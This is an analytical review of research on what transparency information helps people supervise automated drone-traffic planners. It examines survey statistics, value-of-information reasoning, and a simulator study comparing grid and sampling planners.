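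Nagendran and colleagues put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward, where an AI system recommended drug doses and displayed four kinds of explanation at once. Unsafe recommendations drew more looks at the AI screen than safe ones (962 against 704 on average), but nearly all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation itself. The explanations got about 94 looks each in the unsafe cases and 75 in the safe ones, but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

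Even a perfect record of gaze would be an ambiguous measure of what information people need, because they look for a long time at both helpful and confusing things and can take in a well-designed symbol at a glance.

### What improves decisions

Testing whether information helps a supervisor requires a controlled comparison. The experimenter builds two displays that differ in one kind of information and prepares cases with known right answers, including some in which the automation is wrong. Participants either get one display at random or use both in varied order. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, for example, participants chose between two uninhabited vehicles by accepting an automated adviser's recommendation (Plan A) or rejecting it for the alternative (Plan B).

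A supervisor can succeed in two ways, which van de Merwe and colleagues call correct acceptance (accepting a right proposal) and correct rejection (rejecting a wrong one). These need to be scored separately. Suppose the system proposes Plan A in 100 missions and is right in 80. A supervisor who always accepts it gets 80 missions right without supervising anything. One who accepts 68 of the 80 good plans and rejects 12 of the 20 bad ones also gets 80 right, but catches most of the system's mistakes.

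Some studies, including *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, also calculate sensitivity, which is how well a person tells good advice from bad, regardless of how willing they are to accept advice in general. The standard formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the proportion of good plans accepted, F is the proportion of bad plans accepted, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The second person has H = 0.85 and F = 0.40, so d′ is 1.04 + 0.25, or 1.29. Anyone who accepts good and bad plans equally often scores 0.

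Decision time is easy to record, but a fast answer can come from a clear display or from a supervisor who has stopped checking. Decision time is more informative when the experimenter reports it only for correct decisions.

Most researchers measure mental workload by asking people to rate it. In the NASA Task Load Index, people rate six factors: mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration, and their own performance. For each of the 15 possible pairs, they then choose the factor that contributed more to the workload of the task. A factor chosen in five pairs gets a weight of 5/15, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings. Comparing the pairs is tedious, so Zou's participants did it only once for every four sessions. Because people give the ratings after the work, the ratings may miss a few seconds of overload in a quiet session.

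In the best-known test of situation awareness, the experimenter stops the simulation without warning, blanks the screen and asks participants what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, showed 48 people recordings of a person and a robot building a house in the video game Minecraft, and stopped the recordings every two minutes for multiple-choice questions. Because such interruptions disturb the task, they measured performance in a separate experiment. Their results show that improving awareness doesn't guarantee better performance. Explanations of the robot's behaviour improved awareness in the first experiment but made expert players perform worse in the second, apparently because reading them took attention away from the building.

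Displays described as more transparent often add a recommendation as well as more information, so an experimenter who compares them with less transparent displays could easily attribute better decisions to the information alone. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied the two separately in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* and found that the extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it.

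Sometimes the content of a display hardly matters. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced an AI model's verdict raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. An experiment on drone displays could use the same check by giving one group a search display from another flight.

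### What a piece of information is worth

Before anyone builds a display, decision theorists can calculate how much a piece of information could help a supervisor. The information's value is how much having it would reduce the expected loss from the supervisor's best decision.

Suppose 5 per cent of a planner's plans are unsafe. An unsafe plan that goes ahead causes an accident costing 100. Intervening costs 2 and always prevents the accident. Never intervening costs an average of 0.05 × 100 = 5 per plan. Always intervening costs 2 per plan, so it is the better policy for a supervisor who can't tell which plans are unsafe. With a perfect forecast of the outcome, the supervisor intervenes only on the unsafe plans, at an average cost of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 per plan. The forecast is therefore worth 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 per plan.

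Showing the supervisor the planner's search steps and cost scores as well could not improve the decision, because the supervisor already knows which plans are unsafe and intervenes in exactly those. Any detail about the algorithm therefore has zero value for this choice.

When the forecast is imperfect, other information can still be valuable. Suppose the forecast never raises a false alarm but misses a tenth of the unsafe plans. The average cost is then 0.09 for interventions and 0.5 for accidents, or 0.59 in total. About 0.5 per cent of the plans that look safe are unsafe. Intervening is worthwhile only when the risk is above 2 per cent, the point where the expected cost of an accident equals the cost of intervening, so the supervisor is right to leave all these plans alone. Now suppose the planner used an out-of-date wind reading for one in ten of the plans that look safe, and that this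 group includes every unsafe plan the forecast missed. The risk in the group is about 5 per cent, so a supervisor who can see which reading the planner used should intervene there. That lowers the average cost to about 0.28, so knowing which reading was used is worth roughly 0.31. Knowing how many squares the planner searched would still be worth nothing unless it also picked out plans with a risk above 2 per cent.

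The calculation also depends on what the supervisor can work out unaided. A controller who spots four in five unsafe plans from the map alone, with no false alarms, has an average cost of 1.08 without a forecast. The perfect forecast is worth 0.98 to that controller, about half as much as before.

Guo and colleagues first calculate the most that anyone could gain from the information, then how much of that gain people already achieve using their own judgement. Finally, they measure what happens when people get the explanation. Comparing these results makes a failed experiment easier to interpret. If there was little left to gain, a better design would not have helped. If people could have gained a lot but gained little, the display or the training may be at fault.

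They also prove that an explanation calculated entirely from the inputs and the system's output adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. The same is true of a distance forecast, which a perfect reasoner could calculate from the positions, speeds and planned paths on the map, so the result doesn't favour outcomes over algorithms. Either kind of information can help real supervisors, because they can't do the calculations in time or because the system has data they can't see.

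The value of information is therefore an upper limit. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which defines it in the same way, warns that people may misread a signal or give it too much or too little weight. The drone example covers only a single decision, and it leaves out the attention that reading takes and anything a supervisor learns about the planner that will help later.

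### Why the measurements can mislead

People often rate displays they have never used. Respondents to the drone traffic survey had to, because its displays existed only as descriptions and pictures. Springer and Whittaker tested whether such ratings match people's preferences after use. They showed 74 people two versions of their mood program, one with a single overall meter and one that also coloured each word. Before trying them, people expected the word-by-word version to be more accurate. After using both, exactly half preferred each version.

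Thirteen people complained that the coloured words were distracting, but the workload scores for the two versions were the same. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain meter thought it considered the whole text and not just single words. Both versions ran the same model, which only scored words. These people liked the plainer display partly because it hid the program's limits, which a display meant to help someone supervise should show.

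The researchers also choose the items, so participants can't give a high rating to anything left off the list. The wording of an item can determine its rating. "The disadvantages of this route" sounds more useful than "cost values of explored nodes", though a planner might supply the same numbers for both. Asking an open question at the end about what is missing is an easy partial remedy.

Samples are usually small because there are few air traffic controllers and they are busy. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which examines whether people should choose their own transparency information, used a larger sample of 73. The experimenters calculated that they needed this many people, each using both kinds of display, for a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they had seen before (0.43 standard deviations). With 24 people, the chance would be about one in two, and with 16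 only a little better than one in three, so a study of that size that finds no difference is weak evidence that none exists. But the 73 were students, and students choosing vehicles for 150 simulated missions may not need the same information as a controller with real aircraft on the screen.

Liking a display is also different from performing well with it. In the eye-tracking study, the doctors' ratings of the four explanations were unrelated to how much they had looked at them. In an earlier, larger experiment, the same team had 86 intensive-care doctors prescribe doses for patients on a computer, sometimes with AI advice and sometimes with advice plus an explanation (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). Advice with an explanation changed prescriptions no more than advice alone, and doctors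 who called the explanations useful didn't follow the explained advice more closely.

Nagendran and colleagues conclude that such ratings are doubtful evidence that explanations work. That seems right, but whether doctors follow the advice is a doubtful measure too. A good explanation should make a doctor more likely to accept sound advice and reject bad advice, and these effects could cancel out. There was no agreed correct dose, so nobody could score whether a doctor was right to accept or reject the advice. The doctors who found the explanations useful may have been using them to disagree with it.

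## What do air traffic controllers and drone experts say they need?

Nobody yet supervises automated drone traffic as a job, so Zou and Borst surveyed 24 volunteers who might one day do that work. Twelve were licensed air traffic controllers, including some from Rotterdam and Shanghai, and twelve were drone experts, such as engineers at Delft and pilots from companies. The researchers invited drone experts because earlier research had suggested that controllers could not easily handle drone traffic in addition to their regular work.

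In *Investigating Transparency Needs for Supervising Unmanned Air Traffic Management Systems* (2023), Zou and Borst reported the first results, based on participants' ratings of written descriptions of the information. Their 2026 paper reanalyses those ratings and adds a second round in which participants rated pictures of possible displays.

### The questionnaire

The questionnaire described three situations near Rotterdam The Hague Airport. In the simple one, a medical drone is carrying supplies from a hospital in Rotterdam to one in Delft while a crewed aircraft is about to land. The planner proposes a path the supervisor didn't expect. In the failure situation, the planner can't find any path for the same drone. In the complex situation, several drones on different missions must cross the runway approach.

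Participants rated the usefulness of 20 items of information for each of the simple and complex situations, on a scale from 0 ("not at all useful") to 4 ("extremely useful"). They rated only 15 for the failure, because there was no new path to describe. They then sorted the items into groups. In the second round they rated 14 pictures for each of the simple and complex situations. Zou and Borst left the failure out of this round to keep the questionnaire short. Each participant gave 83 ratings in total.

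The wording of the questions, which Zou reprints in the dissertation, probably influenced the answers. For the simple situation, participants had to say what would help them understand "why and how" the system generated a path. For the failure, they had to say what they would like to see to understand why the system failed. Both wordings make people more likely to ask about the algorithm. For the complex situation, the questionnaire mentioned information overload and warned that there might not be time to check everything, which makes people more likely to ask for less information.

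### The preference for operational information

Both groups rated operational information as more useful than engineering information. Zou and Borst averaged each participant's ratings for each kind of information over both rounds. They compared the averages with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the direction of each person's preference and its size relative to other people's.

For each of the twelve controllers, the test subtracts the person's engineering average from their operational average. It then ranks the differences by size, ignoring their sign, from 1 (the smallest) to 12 (the largest), so the ranks add up to 78. The test statistic, V, is the sum of the ranks for controllers who preferred operational information.

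The controllers' V was 74, which leaves 4 for those who preferred engineering information. The effect size is the share of the rank total on one side minus the share on the other, as Statistics How To's *Rank-Biserial Correlation* explains:

r = (74 − 4) / 78 = 0.897.

For the drone experts, V was 63 and the published effect size was 0.909. This matches a calculation with eleven people, whose ranks add up to 66, because (63 − 3) / 66 is 0.909. With twelve people, the result would be (63 − 15) / 78, or 0.615. Presumably one drone expert had the same average for both kinds of information and was left out of the calculation. Software for this statistic, such as rcompanion's *Matched-pairs rank biserial correlation coefficient*, discards zero differences by default.

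The rank sums also show that at most two people in each group disagreed with the majority. Three dissenters would have ranks adding up to at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, but the dissenting ranks add up to only 4 among the controllers and 3 among the drone experts. At least ten controllers and nine drone experts therefore preferred operational information. If each difference were equally likely to favor either kind of information, a result as lopsided as the controllers' would occur about three times in a thousand.

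An effect size near 1 shows that participants largely agreed about which kind of information was more useful, but not that their preference was strong. If all twelve controllers had rated operational information just 0.1 points higher than engineering information, r would be exactly 1. The result is compatible with their finding engineering information fairly useful too. Zou and Borst report that participants generally saw value in all 20 items, although some items were of limited use in some situations.

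### Why the 2023 and 2026 statistics differ

In 2023, Zou and Borst reported V = 544 for the controllers and V = 493.5 for the drone experts. Twelve pairs of averages can't produce a V above 78, so that analysis must have used more pairs. Zou and Borst don't explain this, but they probably counted each person three times, once for each situation, which would give 36 pairs per group and a maximum V of 666.

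The published p-values fit this explanation. For the drone experts, p = 0.004 is about what 35 pairs would give, with one tie dropped. The effect sizes would then be roughly 0.63 for the controllers, if none of their pairs were tied, and 0.57 for the drone experts, both well below the later figures.

Averaging each person's responses first can make a preference look more consistent. Suppose a controller prefers operational information in the simple and complex situations but engineering information after a failure. One of this person's three pairs counts against the trend in the pooled analysis, but the later analysis uses a single average, which probably still favours operational information. The later averages also include a second round without a failure, so the failure situation, which most favours engineering information, has less influence on the result.

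The 2026 analysis is still the better test of an overall preference, because treating three answers from one controller as independent opinions makes the evidence look stronger than it is. But a single average per person can't show when that person's preference changes.

### The participants' reasons

One controller wanted to know why the system had chosen a route and what was wrong with it, but added, "I don't think how it finds this route is useful". A drone expert wanted to know "when, where and how the conflict might occur" and wanted objective figures for checking the proposal, but thought that details of the search could cause information overload. Another drone expert described such details as "things to revisit in hindsight".

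Participants generally found forecasts for the old path less useful than forecasts for the new one, and one of them called the old path "not necessary for avoidance". But a controller considered it "of utmost importance" to know where the loss of separation would happen on the old path and where that location would move to under the new route. A drone expert suggested a simple table comparing the two paths, which would suit both views fairly well.

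Drone experts tended to like seeing the predicted probability of a loss of separation, which could warn them that the planner's solution was uncertain. Controllers seemed more sceptical. One wrote: "ATC [air traffic control] does not control considering probability". Another said that if the separation was too small, the priority would be to increase it, not to compare probabilities.

That rule makes sense when the forecast distance is already below the required distance. If a drone is forecast to pass just outside the required distance, the rule gives no reason to act, but a 20 per cent chance of a loss of separation might be a reason to. Zou and Borst saw this disagreement in the ratings and comments but did not test it separately, so it may not hold for controllers and drone experts in general.

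Participants generally found the wind display the least useful of the domain constraints, although one drone expert pointed out that strong winds and storms create critical situations. Zou and Borst suspect the display scored poorly because wind speed and direction are not directly connected to the supervisor's goals. They suggest marking the areas where wind makes flight unsafe, so that the supervisor doesn't have to work out how it will affect each drone.

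### Failures and heavy traffic

Zou and Borst used a Friedman test on the written ratings to see whether preferences changed with the situation. The test ranks six conditions for each person (two kinds of information in three situations) and checks whether the rankings agree more than they would by chance. The controllers' rankings did (χ² = 23.0, p < 0.001), but the drone experts' did not.

In their written ratings, controllers ranked engineering information least useful in the complex situation, when traffic was heavy. On average, they placed it 2.5 ranks below engineering information after a failure, 2.8 below operational information in the simple situation, and 2.9 below operational information after a failure. No other differences were significant, so the ratings don't establish that controllers wanted engineering information more after a failure than in the simple situation, although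 Zou and Borst describe them that way. That difference may well exist, because a test with twelve people, corrected for 15 comparisons, had little chance of detecting it.

The comments suggest that after a failure, people want to know about more than outcomes. Some participants thought that "everything allowing to understand why the system fails is useful". Others wanted to see the drone's limitations, its manoeuvring space (how far it can fly in the present conditions) and the boundaries of its mission. These are domain constraints, which make up four of the nine items in the engineering average. If a failure led people to rate only those four items higher, by one point each, the average would rise by 0.44 points. Some of the apparent demand for the algorithm's workings may therefore be for facts about constraints such as batteries and airspace.

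The question about what would explain a failure also left out the supervisor's most urgent problem, which is deciding where to send a drone that is already in the air. One participant said that a drone without a feasible path should never cross a route with crewed traffic. To follow that rule, a supervisor needs a forecast of where the traffic will be, but doesn't need to know how the search for a path failed.

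In heavy traffic, participants worried about having too much to read. One thought it more important to "only look at the conclusive information". Zou and Borst point out that this could be a mistake, because more drones also mean more possible conflicts with crewed aircraft. Supervisors may therefore need more help at the same time as they ask for less information. Zou and Borst suggest training supervisors to find the relevant items quickly.

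### After seeing the displays

Ratings changed modestly when participants saw pictures of the displays. Controllers found the information somewhat less useful than they had expected in the simple situation and more useful in the complex one, while drone experts found it less useful in both. Zou and Borst suggest that people disliked visual clutter, but that controllers, who are used to radar screens, may have expected the pictures to combine well into one interface. They did not test either explanation.

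With the pictures, drone experts ranked engineering information significantly below operational information in the complex situation, by 1.5 places out of four (p = 0.027). This was the only significant difference between the two kinds of information within a single situation across both rounds and both groups. For the controllers, the overall test of the picture ratings was significant (p = 0.028), but no individual comparison was. The survey is therefore better evidence of a general preference than of a preference in any particular situation.

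Participants also chose when each of the 14 displays should appear, making 168 choices per group. Controllers most often chose to see a display when they clicked on or hovered over an aircraft (43 choices), followed by never seeing it (36). Drone experts most often wanted displays to appear automatically in a conflict (49) or when they pressed a general button (48), and they chose "never" only 15 times. More than a quarter of the controllers never wanted to see the algorithm's inner workings. But in the complex situation, controllers as a group rated the pictures of those workings higher than the drone experts did.

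At the end of the questionnaire, most participants said that transparency was important for supervision and would affect their trust in the system. However, the questionnaire's introduction, which Zou reprints, had already described sufficient transparency as necessary for adequate supervision. More than half also expected the extra workload to be manageable, but Zou and Borst warn against relying on this because nobody had used the displays with live traffic.

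### Are the two groups alike?

Zou and Borst found no significant difference between controllers and drone experts in how useful they considered each kind of information. In 2023, they suggested that a "one-size-fits-all" display would therefore be possible, and Zou repeats the suggestion in the dissertation. Zou attributes the similarity to participants having to imagine themselves in the same job, so that they needed the same information despite their different backgrounds.

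That is plausible, but the survey was too small to show that the groups are alike. With twelve people in each group, this kind of test would miss a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, usually considered large, about half the time. To conclude that the groups have the same needs, researchers would have to decide in advance how big a difference would matter for the design, then survey enough people to rule it out.

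Two groups can also have similar average ratings but different needs. The controllers often used the ends of the scale and disagreed with one another, especially the tower and area controllers, while the drone experts stayed closer to the middle. If six controllers rated an item 0 and six rated it 4, while all the drone experts rated it 2, the two averages would be identical. But a display that always showed the item would annoy half the controllers, and one that left it out would deprive the other half of information they need. This is a good reason to let people switch items on and off, even if the two professions have the same average ratings.

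The groups also differed on how to intervene. More than half of each group preferred controlling drones directly to setting geofences, which keep the area around a crewed aircraft clear. But as traffic became more complex, controllers leaned towards geofences and drone experts towards direct control. Steering a drone by hand requires knowing where other aircraft will be, and setting a geofence also requires anticipating how the planner will route drones around it. If the two professions would really supervise in these different ways, they may need different information after all.

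### Outcomes and goals

A preference for "operational information" need not include goals, which make up only one item. This is how many items of each type participants rated:

| Type of information | Written ratings, simple and complex | Written ratings, failure | Picture ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected outcomes | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Solution, including aircraft routes | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Goals | 1 | 1 | 1 |
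| Domain constraints (in both averages) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The algorithm's workings | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the operational average in the first column is an equally weighted mean of 15 items, changing the rating for goals from "not at all useful" to "extremely useful" would raise that average by only 4/15, or 0.27 points.

Counting the constraints in both averages usually narrows the gap between them, but in the written round it can also create one. If someone rates every operational item and every item about the algorithm 3, but each constraint 1, the operational average is (33 + 4) / 15 = 2.47 and the engineering average is (15 + 4) / 9 = 2.11. They appear to prefer operational information by 0.36 points. If they rate each constraint 4 instead, the engineering average is 0.18 points higher than the operational one.

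The picture round doesn't have this problem because both averages there contain nine items, including the same four constraints, which cancel out. The drone experts' significant result in the complex situation comes from this round, so the overlap is unlikely to explain the whole preference. Leaving the constraints out of both averages would be a simple way to check the rest.

The sorting task supports treating outcomes as a separate kind of information, but not grouping goals with them. Controllers and drone experts produced almost the same three clusters, which Zou and Borst label "expected outcomes," "solution and solution space," and "internal process." The groups differed only on the required separation, which controllers put with the outcomes and drone experts with the solution and constraints. Both groups put the system's goals in the internal process cluster, along with the cost values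 and the search.

Zou and Borst regard the clusters as a more condensed version of their own scheme and say that the sorting validated its structure. The sorting supports separating outcomes from the algorithm's workings, but participants grouped goals with algorithms rather than with outcomes. If the researchers had followed this grouping, their main comparison would have set outcomes and solutions against goals and algorithms.

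People may have grouped the system's goals with the cost values of possible paths because the two questionnaire items shared a phrase. The questionnaire described the first as the system's "underlying goals and intentions" and the second as the cost values of possible paths "given the system's goals and intentions". Wording may also have helped the outcomes cluster together, since all eight items in that cluster began with the word "Predicted". Repeating the task with differently worded items would show how much the grouping depends on wording.

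The survey was also a poor test of whether supervisors need to know goals, because participants already knew this planner's goal. In 2023, Zou and Borst reported telling them that the planner was time-optimal and avoided conflicts with crewed aircraft. A display that repeats this adds little. The goal is also the same for every drone, while the predicted distance from an aircraft changes between flights. A supervisor might need to learn the goal thoroughly in training and rarely look it up afterwards.

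The survey provides reasonably good evidence that controllers and drone experts say they need to know expected outcomes. Expected outcomes account for most of the written part of the operational average, they form their own cluster, and participants from both professions asked for them in their comments. Participants also preferred them to engineering information, even though the question about the simple situation explicitly asked how the system had generated its path. But the participants were 24 volunteers imagining a job, and their preference is less certain after a failure.

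The evidence about goals comes from one item, which the reported tests never examine separately, and a sorting task in which participants grouped that item with the algorithm. The controller who wanted to know "why it gives this route" may have been asking for the planner's goal, but a forecast of a conflict on the old route could also have answered the question. A fairer test would be to give only some supervisors the planner's goal, have all of them close an area with a geofence, and compare how well the two groups predict where the drones will go.

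## What do supervisors look at in live operation and when the automation fails?

The survey recorded only what people expected to need. To find out what they would use, Zou built a simulator of drone traffic around Rotterdam The Hague Airport and logged every display that participants switched on while supervising the traffic. The participants were sixteen staff and students from Delft, all drone experts or drone traffic researchers.

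After ten training runs, each participant supervised eight measured runs of five minutes. The main task was to keep drones at least 1 km horizontally from crewed aircraft. The secondary task was to get the drones to their destinations with little delay. Participants could take over a drone to give it a heading, send it straight to its destination or land it. They could also hand it back to the software and set geofences.

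The simple scenarios had eight drones and three crewed aircraft, and the complex ones had sixteen drones and four crewed aircraft, including an emergency helicopter. At each level of complexity, there was a normal scenario and one in which the planner could not find a new route for one drone. In the complex failure scenario, this drone was heading for conflicts with two crewed aircraft. Participants went through all four scenarios twice, with a different planning algorithm each time and the map mirrored so that they would not recognise the traffic.

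The screen always showed a 1 km circle around each crewed aircraft, and participants could click on any aircraft or drone to see its route. They could switch on eight more displays, which were all off at the start of a run.

| Display | Content | How participants used it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict forecast, current route | The closest point of approach to a crewed aircraft | Heavily, often from the start of a run |
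| Conflict forecast, direct route | The same, if the drone flew straight to its destination | Often on, but with few requests for details |
| Waypoint states | Battery, arrival time and change of heading at each turning point | Some kept it on, others almost never opened it |
| Wind | Speed and direction across the map | Brief glances before intervening |
| Geofence grid | The squares that participants could close | Least of all |
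| Manoeuvring space | How far the drone could stray and still reach its destination | Mostly after failures |
| Explored space | The points and paths the planner had examined | Mostly after failures |
| Search process | A slider for stepping through the search | In 8 of 128 runs (6.25 per cent) |

None of the eight showed the planner's goal, so the experiment can't settle whether supervisors need to know it.

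### Watching the forecasts

Many participants switched on both conflict forecasts as soon as a run began. A cross on the drone's route marked its closest point of approach and turned red if the predicted distance was below 1 km. Zou found clear differences in display time among the five displays that people used enough to analyse (χ² = 29.1, p < 0.001). Participants left the current-route forecast on significantly longer than the waypoint states, the manoeuvring space or the explored space.

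They also kept the direct-route forecast on much of the time, but mainly consulted it when they were thinking of sending a drone straight to its target. They could right-click a cross to see the predicted distance and time, and all 16 participants did this more often for the current route than for the direct one (V = 136, the highest possible value with 16 people).

Zou thinks people relied on the forecasts because drones and crewed aircraft fly at such different speeds. Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second is 2 km, or 100 seconds, from the point where its route crosses an approach path. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second covers 7 km in that time, so the drone could conflict with an aircraft that is now 7 km from the crossing. If a headwind halves the drone's speed, the drone takes 200 seconds and the possible conflict is with an aircraft 14 km away. Few people could keep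 doing this calculation for a screen full of drones.

Participants who had the same forecasts also made different choices. In the normal runs, some shortened routes to save time and accepted a smaller margin, while others lengthened routes despite the delay. About 30 per cent took no control action because they had concluded that the traffic would stay safe without intervention.

Participants' usefulness ratings at the end of the experiment broadly matched what they had used. They rated the forecast for the current route most useful and considered the geofence grid and the search process largely irrelevant to the task. Almost nobody right-clicked to see the cost values of explored paths. These ratings are better evidence than ratings of pictures because the participants had just spent two or three hours in the laboratory, mostly working with the displays.

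However, the participants had already learned during the briefing and training how the planners worked, so they had less reason to step through a search again. A new supervisor might do so much more often. Zou suggests the search process may be more useful for training and for analysis afterwards.

In the two normal scenarios, doubling the number of drones to sixteen did not significantly change people's use of the current-route forecast, the manoeuvring space or the explored space. The survey's respondents had expected to want less information in heavy traffic, but sixteen drones may not count as heavy traffic when software safely handles most of them.

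### Two ways to search, two ways to fail

The two planners search for routes in nearly opposite ways. The grid planner, Zeta\*-SIPP, divides the map into squares 1 km wide. It tries the direct route first and, if that is blocked, tries longer and longer routes until the best remaining one is free of conflicts. If it searches the whole area without finding such a route, it reports a failure.

The sampling planner, Informed RRT\*, grows a tree of possible paths from the drone's position towards randomly chosen points. It adds a branch only if the drone could fly along it without a conflict. When the tree reaches the destination, the planner has a usable route, which it then tries to improve. *Informed RRT\** (Gammell, Srinivasa and Barfoot, 2014) introduced this method for fixed obstacles, and Zou adapted it to moving aircraft.

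Their improvement was to stop sampling places that can't lead to a shorter route. If the best route so far has length c, a shorter one can only pass through points x for which

|start − x| + |x − destination| < c.

These points form an ellipse. If the destination is 8 km away and the route is 10 km, the ellipse is 10 km long and √(10² − 8²) = 6 km wide. If the planner finds a 9 km route, the width shrinks to about 4.1 km. The grid planner also searches within an ellipse, but its ellipse grows outwards from the direct route.

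The planners' failures mean different things. Gammell and colleagues explain that grid searches can often guarantee finding a route if one exists at the resolution of the grid. Random sampling guarantees only that the probability of finding a route approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. A supervisor who sees the grid planner fail can therefore suspect that the squares are too large, while the sampling planner may have missed a route by chance. For example, if every route has to use a gap that covers 1 per cent of the search area, 200 random points will all miss the gap with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent.

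Zou stopped the sampling planner after 200 samples or 150 points in the tree. Zou set this limit so that the planner would fail in the same scenarios as the grid planner. Most participants then found a way through by hand, so the failures came from the planners' settings, not a lack of safe routes. If no safe route had existed, a supervisor might have needed to know only that it was time to land the drone.

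### Why a failure changes what supervisors need

Participants used the manoeuvring space and the explored space for significantly longer in each failure scenario than in either normal scenario. In the normal scenarios, the median time with the explored space open was close to zero for both planners.

When the planner works, the supervisor can judge its proposed route by the expected outcome without knowing how the planner found it. After a failure, a forecast still shows how soon the drone's existing route will bring it too close to an aircraft, but the supervisor has to come up with an alternative without the planner.

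Knowing the cause helps the supervisor because the remedy depends on it. If the battery is nearly empty, a long detour is useless and the drone may have to land. If the grid is too coarse, there may be a gap that a person could steer through. If a crewed aircraft has just appeared, the supervisor needs to find a way around it.

Causes like the battery and the new aircraft are unrelated to the algorithm's internal workings. Some participants were confused when the planner failed, but understood at once when they noticed that a new crewed aircraft would cross the drone's path. A message in the corner of the screen had announced the change, but they had been watching the map. Zou concludes that highlighting such changes on the map may explain a failure better than showing the details of the search.

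Participants used the manoeuvring space, which shows a domain constraint, to check how far they could steer the drone by hand. Only one of the two displays that became more popular after failures, the explored space, showed the algorithm's internal workings.

Participants used the explored space partly to find a way out. The sampling planner's tree seems well suited to this because each branch is a stretch that the drone could fly without a conflict. In one failure that Zou illustrates, the headwind had kept every branch on the left from crossing an aircraft's corridor, which suggested that the drone had a better chance on the right. One participant said the tree "gave me more intuition on where to look for feasible solutions".

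Supervisors can get only hints from the tree, because an empty area may be blocked or may have received few random points, and a long branch doesn't guarantee that the rest of the way is clear. The grid planner's picture is tidier but probably harder to use for this purpose, since its ellipse spreads equally to both sides of the direct route even when one side is more promising.

After choosing a direction, the supervisor needs a forecast again, this time for their own plan. The simulator was poor at providing one. Participants often had to enter several headings before they found one they liked. One wanted to click on the map to add a waypoint, and another asked to see what the drone traffic software (UTM) would do before handing a drone back to it, because "sometimes I switched back to the UTM but then regretted it". The failure had made participants want more information about expected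 outcomes as well as about the algorithm.

### How well participants handled the failures

In the simple failure, 15 of the 16 participants solved the problem with each planner. In the complex failure, 11 did so with the grid planner and 12 with the sampling planner. The only loss of separation in the experiment happened in a simple failure, when a participant was so keen to complete the deliveries that they didn't order a drone to land even though it was very close to an aircraft.

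Some participants in the complex failure kept taking over the drone and handing it back, hoping the planner would now find a route, but it often failed again for the same reasons. Zou proposes that the software should keep checking for a route and notify the supervisor when it finds one. Supervisors would then know there was no point in handing the drone back before they got a message.

During the complex failure, most participants concentrated on the stranded drone and left the others to the software. They also looked up the details of conflict forecasts less often in the failure scenarios, probably because they had no time. This worked in a five-minute run with one failure, but it would be dangerous if a second drone got into trouble while the supervisor was busy with the first.

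It is unclear how much the displays contributed to these results, because everyone had access to all eight. The explored space may have helped people solve the problem, or they may have opened it because they were stuck. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants who could choose opened the fuller display on 41 per cent of missions, and more often on missions they found difficult, but their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. Testing the value of the explored space would require withholding it from some participants during the same failures.

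The experiment also made failures unusually easy to notice. The planner failed in half of the measured runs, shortly after training, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A supervisor who had watched the planner work correctly for months might take much longer to notice a failure, and would then have less time to study a search tree.

### Is one kind of algorithm easier to supervise?

Zou suggests that sampling planners may suit supervision better, mainly because participants reported a lower workload with a sampling planner in the complex failure (p = 0.044, r = 0.6). The planners did not differ significantly in how long people used the explored space, how often they took control, or how their interventions affected delay and separation.

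The workload result is fairly weak. If workload did not really differ between planners in any of the four scenarios, four independent tests would still have a nearly one in five chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of giving at least one p < 0.05. Zou describes a correction for multiple comparisons between displays and between scenarios, but not for this comparison between planners.

The lower workload could also have come from repeated planning attempts rather than from the picture of the tree. As a drone uses up its battery, the area it can reach shrinks, so the same 200 samples cover it more densely. This makes the sampling planner more likely to find a route on a later attempt, as Zou also points out. A participant who kept handing the drone back might therefore have had an easier time without looking at the tree. Testing the sampling planner with and without its tree on the screen would separate these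 explanations.

Ten participants preferred the sampling planner and six the grid planner. A split at least this uneven would occur about 45 per cent of the time if people had chosen at random. Those who preferred the grid planner disliked the sampling planner's randomness and valued getting the optimal route. Frustration was generally higher with the sampling planner, although the grid planner put people under more time pressure. Zou suggests using the grid planner by default and letting supervisors switch to the sampling planner after a failure. This sounds sensible, but supervisors would have to learn how both algorithms behave.

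A small study with professional air traffic controllers also suggests that the type of algorithm matters. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, had controllers think aloud while they watched two programs direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and chooses only the next instruction, while Falcon optimises complete plans for several aircraft together. The screen highlighted the aircraft each program treated as relevant to a decision and showed Falcon's plans.

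The controllers found Hawk easier to interpret and could diagnose one of its mistakes. It had treated a slower aircraft as a risk because a faster one was catching up with it, but the controllers considered the 12-knot difference negligible. They liked seeing Falcon's complete plans, though one commented that "it is a lot to interpret". Falcon had both a more complicated algorithm and more on its screen, so the two effects can't be separated in this study. The controllers also only watched, and Procter and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

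Despite the hint in favour of random sampling, the Delft group's more recent planner searches a grid by fixed rules. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) presents this planner, which is for crewed aircraft. Its search tree can be traced from start to finish, and the planner can also show which positions an aircraft can safely reach. The faster version took an average of 3.2 milliseconds to find a path in a Dutch sector, quick enough for a controller to try out a change and see the result immediately. This is close to the preview that participants in the drone simulator asked for. Zou and colleagues have not yet tested the planner with controllers, and they note that being able to inspect an algorithm is different from understanding it.

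### Would air traffic controllers use the same information?

Zou did not recruit professional controllers, partly because the survey had found no significant difference between them and the drone experts. But the survey was too small to show that the two groups would behave alike.

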